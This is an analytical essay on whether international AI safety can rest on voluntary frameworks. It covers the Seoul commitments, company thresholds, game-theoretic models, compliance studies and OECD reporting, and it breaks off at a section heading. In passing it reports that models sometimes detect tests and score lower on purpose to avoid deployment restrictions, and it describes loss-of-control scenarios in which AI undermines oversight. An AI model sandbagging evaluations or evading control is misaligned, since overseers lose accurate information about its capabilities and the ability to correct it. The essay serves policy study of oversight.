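# Can international AI safety cooperation rest on voluntary frameworks for assessing frontier model risk?

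## What a voluntary assessment framework is and what it must achieve

A voluntary assessment framework for frontier AI is an agreed set of steps, not required by law, for testing the most capable AI models and managing their risks. Some are policies that a company publishes about its own conduct, and others are texts that ministers and company executives sign together. The aim is to find out, before a model reaches the public, whether it could help someone do serious harm or could escape human control, and to make its release depend on the answer.

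A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. It acquires these abilities through training on vast amounts of data, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights, rather than through hand-written rules. Developers therefore have to test it to learn what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

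Which models count as frontier models is debatable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an international body based in Beijing, defines them by capability alone and sets no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. A fixed threshold would be easier to apply, but developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a threshold based on training compute may miss models that matter.

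Most safety frameworks (developers' published policies on severe risk) concentrate on three dangers, one of which is cyberattack. Models can find flaws in software and write malicious code. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same skill is useful to defenders, so a high score does not settle how a developer should respond.

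For biological and chemical weapons, testers want to know whether a model gives a novice meaningful help. It is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials would still hold the novice back, and a fully realistic test could require doing part of the dangerous work.

The third danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the access to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some considering human extinction a plausible outcome and others finding the whole scenario implausible.

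### From a test result to a release decision

An assessment usually begins with a threat model, which describes how a particular harm could occur and what an AI model would have to contribute to it. The next step is evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others use red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the model they are testing.

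The developer then compares the results with a risk threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues call the usual form an "if-then commitment". For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security around the weights, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer judges how much risk remains, sometimes in a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It then decides whether and how to release the model. It can withhold the model, open it to a small group, offer it through its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A mistaken assessment does the most damage when the weights are published, because the developer cannot recall them.

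In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. Although nobody had demonstrated the danger, the failure to rule it out was enough to trigger the precaution. This is a sensible way to use a threshold when the tests are poor.

The tests are also often poor. Models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access. The last step, the developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, is the least supervised. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

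### Pledges, agreements, declarations and treaties

The word "commitment" covers several instruments that bind different parties. A company pledge is one developer's promise about its own conduct, and the developer writes the terms, interprets them and can change them. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 developers made such pledges jointly. An agreement between a government and a company adds a second party with its own interests, typically an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models), which gains access to a model. If the agreement is voluntary, the developer can still refuse it or withdraw.

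A non-binding declaration between states records what governments intend or believe. The Bletchley Declaration, which followed the first AI safety summit in 2023, recognised particular safety risks at the frontier of AI but did not legally require anyone to test for them. Some texts fit more than one of these types. Governments signed the Paris Call of November 2026 alongside developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

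The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law and requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Developers are not states, so a treaty on model assessment would reach them only through national rules. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes this problem in treaties on air pollution. A state promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, but power companies and motorists produce the gas, so the state has to build and enforce a domestic regime before emissions fall. A treaty on frontier models would need the same kind of regime, including officials able to judge an evaluation.

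Agreements differ in legal force, precision and delegation, which is the authority that the parties give to someone else to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. International lawyers call an agreement "hard" when it is high on all three, or at least on legal force and delegation, and "soft" when it falls short on some of them. A binding treaty could therefore be too vague to require much, and a non-binding framework could set exact thresholds and give an outsider the job of checking them.

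### A two-developer example

Bengio and colleagues point to competition and harm to others as reasons a developer might need an agreement in order to act prudently. A company that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the damage from a bad release would fall on third parties.

Suppose there are two developers. Carrying out an assessment costs a developer 4, counting staff, computing and delay. The assessment is worth 3 to each developer, including the one that didn't carry it out, because a disaster with either developer's model would turn customers and regulators against both.

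| | The other assesses | The other skips |
|---|---|---|
| **You assess** | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get −1, the other gets 3 |
| **You skip** | You get 3, the other gets −1 | You get 0, the other gets 0 |

If both developers assess, each gains 3 from each assessment and loses 4 by doing its own, which leaves it with 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. A developer who assesses alone gets 3 − 4 = −1, while its rival gets 3. Whatever the other does, a developer is better off by 1 if it skips the assessment. Both therefore skip and end with 0, although both would prefer 2, a situation known as the prisoners' dilemma.

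A penalty can change the choice if its expected size, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds 1. If one in four skipped assessments is detected, the penalty must be greater than 4, which is more than the whole cost of the assessment. Halving the chance of detection doubles the penalty required.

The developers may also keep each other assessing without an outside authority if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose each assesses for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Assessing in every round is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, which equals 2/(1 − *d*). Skipping is worth 3 now and nothing afterwards. Assessing is therefore at least as good as skipping when 2/(1 − *d*) is at least 3, which requires *d* to be at least one third.

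That figure is not demanding, but it assumes that every skipped assessment is detected. If only one in four is detected, the weight a developer places on the next round has to reach two thirds. The figure also assumes that there will be a next round and that the developer cares about it. A developer close to bankruptcy, or one convinced that the coming release will decide the market, may care very little about later rounds. The punishment also leaves the public with two untested models instead of one, because the honest developer responds to a missing assessment by dropping its own.

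If the cost falls to 2, a developer that assesses alone gets 3 − 2 = 1, rather than the 0 it would get if neither assessed. If both assess, each gets 4, rather than the 3 it would get by skipping while the other assesses. Each developer therefore does better by assessing whatever the other does, and no enforcement is needed. If the cost instead rises to 5 and the worth stays at 3, each developer still gets 1 when both assess, but either could gain 2 more by skipping. The expected penalty must then exceed 2, and the weight on the next round must be at least two thirds even with perfect detection. In general, for any cost *c* between 3 and 6, the gain from skipping is *c* − 3 and the required weight is (*c* − 3)/3.

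If an assessment costs more than 6, the two developers would agree to skip it, and both would keep that agreement. The table does not include effects on the public. Even if an assessment that costs 7 would spare everyone else a loss of 50, the developers would not agree to it in a bargain between themselves. Cheaper tests, shared methods and better tools can lower the cost of an assessment enough to make it self-enforcing, but they cannot make developers value harms that they do not bear.

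### Four questions for any voluntary regime

The example turns on a few quantities, and four questions about a real arrangement bring them out.

Whoever sets the assessment criteria decides how much the assessment costs and how useful it is. These criteria are the abilities tested, the methods used and the results that count as unacceptable. A developer that sets its own criteria can meet all its commitments by committing only to what it already does.

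The chance that a skipped or careless assessment comes to light depends on who checks. Verification, in the strict sense, means checking a party's claims with evidence that the party does not control, and regimes do this in very different ways. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the organisation behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out routine and special inspections, while most human rights treaty bodies work differently. Checking is limited for frontier AI. The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

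A failure can bring penalties other than a fine. A government can refuse to buy the model, an insurer can raise its price, other signatories can expel the offender, or a law can apply to those who refuse the framework or break it. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2003) treats treaty form, compulsory dispute resolution and monitoring as "design elements" that make a promise more credible because each gives parties more to lose by breaking an agreement. A voluntary framework by definition lacks treaty form, so its credibility has to come from elsewhere.

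Whether the bargain holds depends partly on who stays outside it. In the example, a third developer who never assesses would get 6 from the efforts of the other two without doing any of the work. That is unfair, but the two who assess still get 2 each, so the bargain survives. It fails if the outsider also takes their customers while they are busy testing and each loses more than 2 as a result, because they would then do better with no agreement. The arrangement can therefore survive the absence of a developer with a weak product, but may collapse if the absent developer is at the frontier.

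### Why states choose soft rules, and what high compliance proves

States often have good-faith reasons to prefer non-binding rules. Soft agreements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, and make compromise easier between parties that differ in power or in kind, including companies and activists. They also suit uncertainty, because the parties can learn how a problem develops before they commit to a detailed rule. These advantages fit frontier AI rather well, since a threshold written in one year may mean little in the next. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) notes that the study of soft law is unsettled. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) examines how soft rules can replace binding ones, support them or work against them. The last of these matters here, since a government may hold back from legislating because a voluntary text already exists.

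On whether the parties will keep such promises, Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because governments save effort by following an established rule, long negotiations bring a treaty into line with its signatories' interests, and officials feel obliged to obey the law.

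On this view, most breaches are not calculated but arise because the text is ambiguous, because a party lacks the money, staff or skill to do what it promised, or because the changes a treaty requires take time. The remedies are clearer terms, practical help and openness, with sanctions in a minor role.

One of Chayes and Chayes's cases, which is close to that of a developer assessing itself, shows why good faith inside an organisation does little to reassure a rival. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaching the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A special legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each proposed test against intricate internal rules and, by Chayes and Chayes's account, applied them conscientiously. But no Soviet lawyer had seen the rules, which were secret and relied on design limits that an outsider could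 not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests cleared in the same way.

Their argument applies only in part to voluntary AI frameworks. Ambiguity and incapacity are both present. Two honest teams could disagree about when help to a novice becomes "meaningful", and many governments have few people who could tell them which was right. But the supports for compliance are weaker than they are for treaties. A company that drafts a pledge alone has not spent years negotiating it with those who will rely on it, and the duty to obey treaties does not cover such a pledge.

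The main criticism of this school of thought came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that states generally comply with treaties but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They compare that inference to the reasoning of a school board member who cuts her district's orchestra rehearsals by 75%, counts no more wrong notes at its concerts than in a neighbouring district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose which treaties to join, and they avoid promises they expect to break.

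She needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth", which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They show, in a model of two states that trade with each other, that deeper agreements need heavier punishment. Without a treaty, each state would charge a tariff of 100%, and each discounts the future at 5% a period. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation supports a cut of at most about 37%. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen, just as it did when the cost of an assessment rose from 4 to 5.

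The historical evidence is suggestive but less clear. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, which was close to what both sides had planned anyway. Oil tankers are a more informative case because the rules changed while the problem stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the limit. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks instead. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and a port could detain a ship that did not, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both the checking and the penalty had improved, so the case does not show which mattered more, but it is evidence against relying on openness alone.

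Downs and colleagues concede that their estimates of depth are crude, since nobody observes what a state would have done without a treaty, and that some deep agreements have little enforcement. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Chayes and Chayes reply to the charge of shallowness that a loose first agreement may be the start of more serious attention to a problem, which is a fair point. It takes years to see from the record whether a particular agreement deepens.

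Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that an agreement can also fail when its members comply perfectly. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Likewise, a developer could run every test in its safety framework, stay below every threshold and still release a dangerous model if it had set the thresholds in the wrong place.

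The compliance rate of a voluntary AI framework is therefore weak evidence of its effect unless we know what the signatories would have done without signing. Several developers had begun to publish safety frameworks in 2023, before anyone asked them to at an international summit. A later promise to publish one required little change from those companies, which makes it shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, but it required a real change from a developer with no such policy.

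## The Seoul commitments and the thresholds companies set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The UK and South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These organisations included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

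AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of policy documents, contains eight commitments. Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose those thresholds, and describe in advance what it would do if a model reached them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatory agreed not to develop or deploy the model. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

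The company makes every judgement in that sequence. It chooses which harms to consider and how much risk is too much, and it may go ahead if, by its own assessment, the remaining risk is below the threshold. Its home government can contribute to the choice, again "as appropriate". But on the last day of the summit, according to the law firm Freshfields, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds in time for Paris. In the frameworks they later published, companies set their own thresholds.

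The arrangements for checking compliance are just as loose. Companies agreed to assign responsibility for the commitments internally, to be open about how they carry them out, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in their assessments. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the public benefit. The text names nobody to receive reports or hear complaints and contains no penalty. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute the early access to models they had agreed to at Bletchley. When the magazine asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul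 agreements "speak for themselves".

### Who published a framework

Most of the signatories had to write a framework from scratch. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published one, and another 13 that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not yet published theirs.

The number of companies with published frameworks later rose to 12. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It also names six companies that had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Four of these 18 companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA) were not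 among the original 16 signatories, which brings the total number of signatories to 20. IBM and Samsung, both original signatories, appear on neither list.

Twelve out of 20 is a modest result for a promise that had a fixed deadline and that anyone could check on a company's website. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published its final version in August. The total was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

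The leading American developers have all published frameworks, so the gap does not affect most frontier models, but it weakens the commitments as an international arrangement. None of the 12 companies that published is Chinese, and two of China's main developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the commitments.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100% for an exemplary provision. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI received 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

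The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had written on each criterion. The answer was 54%, three times the median. The four areas, which count equally towards the total, differ a good deal:

| Area | Best company | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
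| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

Governance includes board committees, risk officers and internal audit, which banks and airlines have long had. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could adopt these practices but mostly haven't, whereas possibly nobody yet knows how to do risk analysis well.

The absolute scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, so the comparison with other companies' provisions is more informative. Even that comparison may overstate what is achievable, because a company far from the frontier can promise a great deal when it is unlikely to have to deliver soon. Companies outside the five leading developers earned 16 of the 65 top scores. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study scores what companies wrote, and they may do more or less than that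 in practice.

Its findings on thresholds are most relevant to the Seoul text, in which the signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for giving thresholds in numbers. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) vary in precision. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One test for the "Critical" level in AI self-improvement is much more precise. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months.

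Companies also differ on how bad a harm must be to count. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. None of the companies states how likely such an event would have to be before it held a model back. Cohere leaves out loss of control because it considers research on it immature, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI include it. Two companies could therefore test the same model, follow their frameworks exactly and reach opposite decisions.

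### Revisions and rivals

The Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approach, provided they explained the changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues followed two companies that revised their frameworks during the study, and found that both had weakened promises without a clear justification. In its draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

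Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The next version replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates" and no longer named the internal councils responsible for decisions. A company may simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so.

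Google DeepMind also changed its framework so that it can justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. Meta and OpenAI have similar provisions. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall below it if a rival's model were equally dangerous. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

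The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for what rivals do. But companies may define their thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", so they can write that exception into the threshold.

These clauses have some merit because they resemble the strategy in the two-developer example, where each developer assesses for as long as the other does. That strategy can keep both developers assessing, but it depends on each being able to see what the other has done. Under the clauses, a company judges its rival's safeguards from the outside and has a commercial interest in finding them inadequate. If it relaxes its own safeguards in response, it also lowers the standard against which the next company measures itself.

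Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a clause that lets the company loosen its restrictions, and the second version broadened it. The first version, from September 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version allowed it whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the policy was unconditional. They had some reason to, because the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

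In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that language. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights is now a recommendation for the industry. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

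In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, in which case it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a rival that has poor safeguards, which is the situation a voluntary framework most needs to address. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. If it decides to go ahead largely on the argument that it adds little to the risk from others, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

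Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Higher levels might require some security measures that no company could achieve alone, and governments had moved slowly. Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold means a costly pause, a company has a reason not to find that it has crossed it.

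They think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that others will use the change as an excuse. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also welcome its new risk reports, which cover models used inside the company as well as those it sells, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself. This seems a fair judgement of Anthropic, but the episode is discouraging for voluntary frameworks in general, because the company that published the first one has concluded that it cannot promise to stop alone.

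### When a model reaches the threshold

A self-imposed threshold can still restrict a company's work. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a model called Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

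Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

These are real setbacks for OpenAI, which announced the finding itself. It was responding partly to its framework and partly to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI complied with the framework, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. The framework allows this if failing to rule out the Critical level is different from reaching it, or if the new controls were the safeguards that OpenAI had to specify.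 On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written down a full standard. OpenAI's leadership has the final decision under the framework, and the company announced in the same August statement that it would revise the framework.

### Do companies keep their promises?

The best evidence of how companies act on voluntary commitments comes from an earlier set of pledges. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledges covered red-teaming, information sharing, security for model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on society's greatest challenges. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed nearly all of them, so the record on these pledges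 is also relevant to the Seoul commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, met four.

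Security for model weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks. The study's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the individual scores. Some of these companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI safety institute.

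Some of the high marks are also less impressive than they look. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies do not make audio or visual models and received the points automatically. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other actions worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

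A score of 53% therefore means that an outsider could confirm about half of the promises from the companies' own documents, not that companies broke the other 47%. The study also doesn't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices were closer to the text of the pledges. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they did because they signed.

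Anthropic (2026) is a rare example of a company recording its own lapses. An October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes lists several ways it had fallen short of its first policy. One set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company deserves credit for disclosing even a three-day delay, but it also wrote the rule, found the breach, assessed its importance and relaxed the rule itself.

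### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but published no safety report with it. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". Anyone could use the model for free. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the omission appeared to break promises the company had made to the White House and in Seoul. Google later published a six-page model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version.

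In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter, published by PauseAI (2025), listed three promises: to test models before deployment with input from independent evaluators, to be open about the process, and to disclose how outsiders such as governments take part. Google's model card had no substantive detail on external evaluations, and the company had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

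A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, some by the UK institute and other outside testers. According to Google, the institute received the model only after its release.

The Seoul text does not make clear whether Google broke its commitments. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google maintains that it did. They promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the UK institute late access is not clearly a breach. The text sets no deadline or required form for public transparency, so a short model card several weeks after release might be enough. The critics have a stronger case on disclosure. Google had promised to explain what part governments play in its assessments, and for months it would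 not answer a direct question about it. The "experimental" label is a weak defence, because a free public release is a deployment in any ordinary sense. If the label were enough to postpone reporting, any company could use it to delay reporting on any model.

Somebody with the authority to interpret the text could have settled these points quickly, but the commitments give neither host government that authority. The lawmakers could only ask Google to set a timetable for future reports. Publicity may have had some effect, since the model card appeared after the first critical press reports, and by August the company was willing to name the UK institute as a tester.

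### What later laws took from the frameworks

Defenders of voluntary frameworks point to their influence on law. Anthropic says that it meant its policy to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice then began to require large developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund, who are more detached, also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Because several companies already had frameworks, legislators could see that they were feasible and had working examples to draw on. On this view, the Seoul commitments were a stage on the way to regulation and should not be judged as a finished system.

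The chronology supports this argument, although it can't show what legislators would have done without the frameworks. Unlike the Seoul text, the laws set a consequence for failure. Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. But the company still writes the framework, so the fine gives it a reason to promise less or to put its promises in another document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May 2026, publishing a document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules and keeping its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond them. The most ambitious promises may therefore remain in documents that companies can rewrite without penalty.

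## OECD reporting and joint testing by national institutes

Each company framework has its own tests and thresholds, so a government cannot tell which company's model is more dangerous by comparing their frameworks. Governments have set up two international arrangements to make assessments easier to compare. Under one, companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. Under the other, government institutes test the same models together and try to agree on testing methods.

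### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023, the G7 group of wealthy democracies, chaired by Japan, issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor who applied the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire with advice from leading developers and launched it on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had promised to answer. Six are American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and seven are Japanese.

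The questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* follow the code's 11 actions, which include risk assessment, security, research and the labelling of AI-generated content. The answers describe policies and practices, so a company can complete the form without reporting test results for any model.

The OECD published reports from 19 organisations in the first round, and the total reached 25 by the end of 2025. Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecoms companies, advisory firms and educational institutions. The OECD (2025) analysed the answers of 20 organisations in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and reported that many were developing more sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves. But the organisations differed widely in how they identified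 and evaluated risks, and in which risks concerned them, which is a problem because comparability is one of the framework's stated aims.

In late May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which is simpler and also invites reports from organisations that use advanced AI without developing it. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 organisations reported between June and September 2026.

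The new version also includes questions about AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach.

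These counts are useful, but they measure what organisations choose to write. Two companies could both tick a box saying they red-team their models before release, even if one gave two employees a week to do it and the other paid twenty outside specialists for three months. A company can explain this in the free text, but it does not have to. The OECD publishes the reports, but the framework has no step for checking answers against a company's records or testing its models.

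Percentages across the group are even harder to interpret. Each of the 26 agent users counts once, whether it has a handful of internal research agents or agents in thousands of product releases. The group is also self-selected, since reporting is voluntary. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima Process, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a page by the policy research centre CAIDP, but in early May only 25 organisations had published a report. We can also infer little about frontier developers from the rise from 25 to 31 organisations, because the OECD has widened the invitation to small firms and users.

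Journalists, customers and a company's own staff can hold the company to its public answers to the questionnaire, and other companies can copy good practices from them. But somebody has to test the models to find out whether those practices work.

### A network of institutes, renamed

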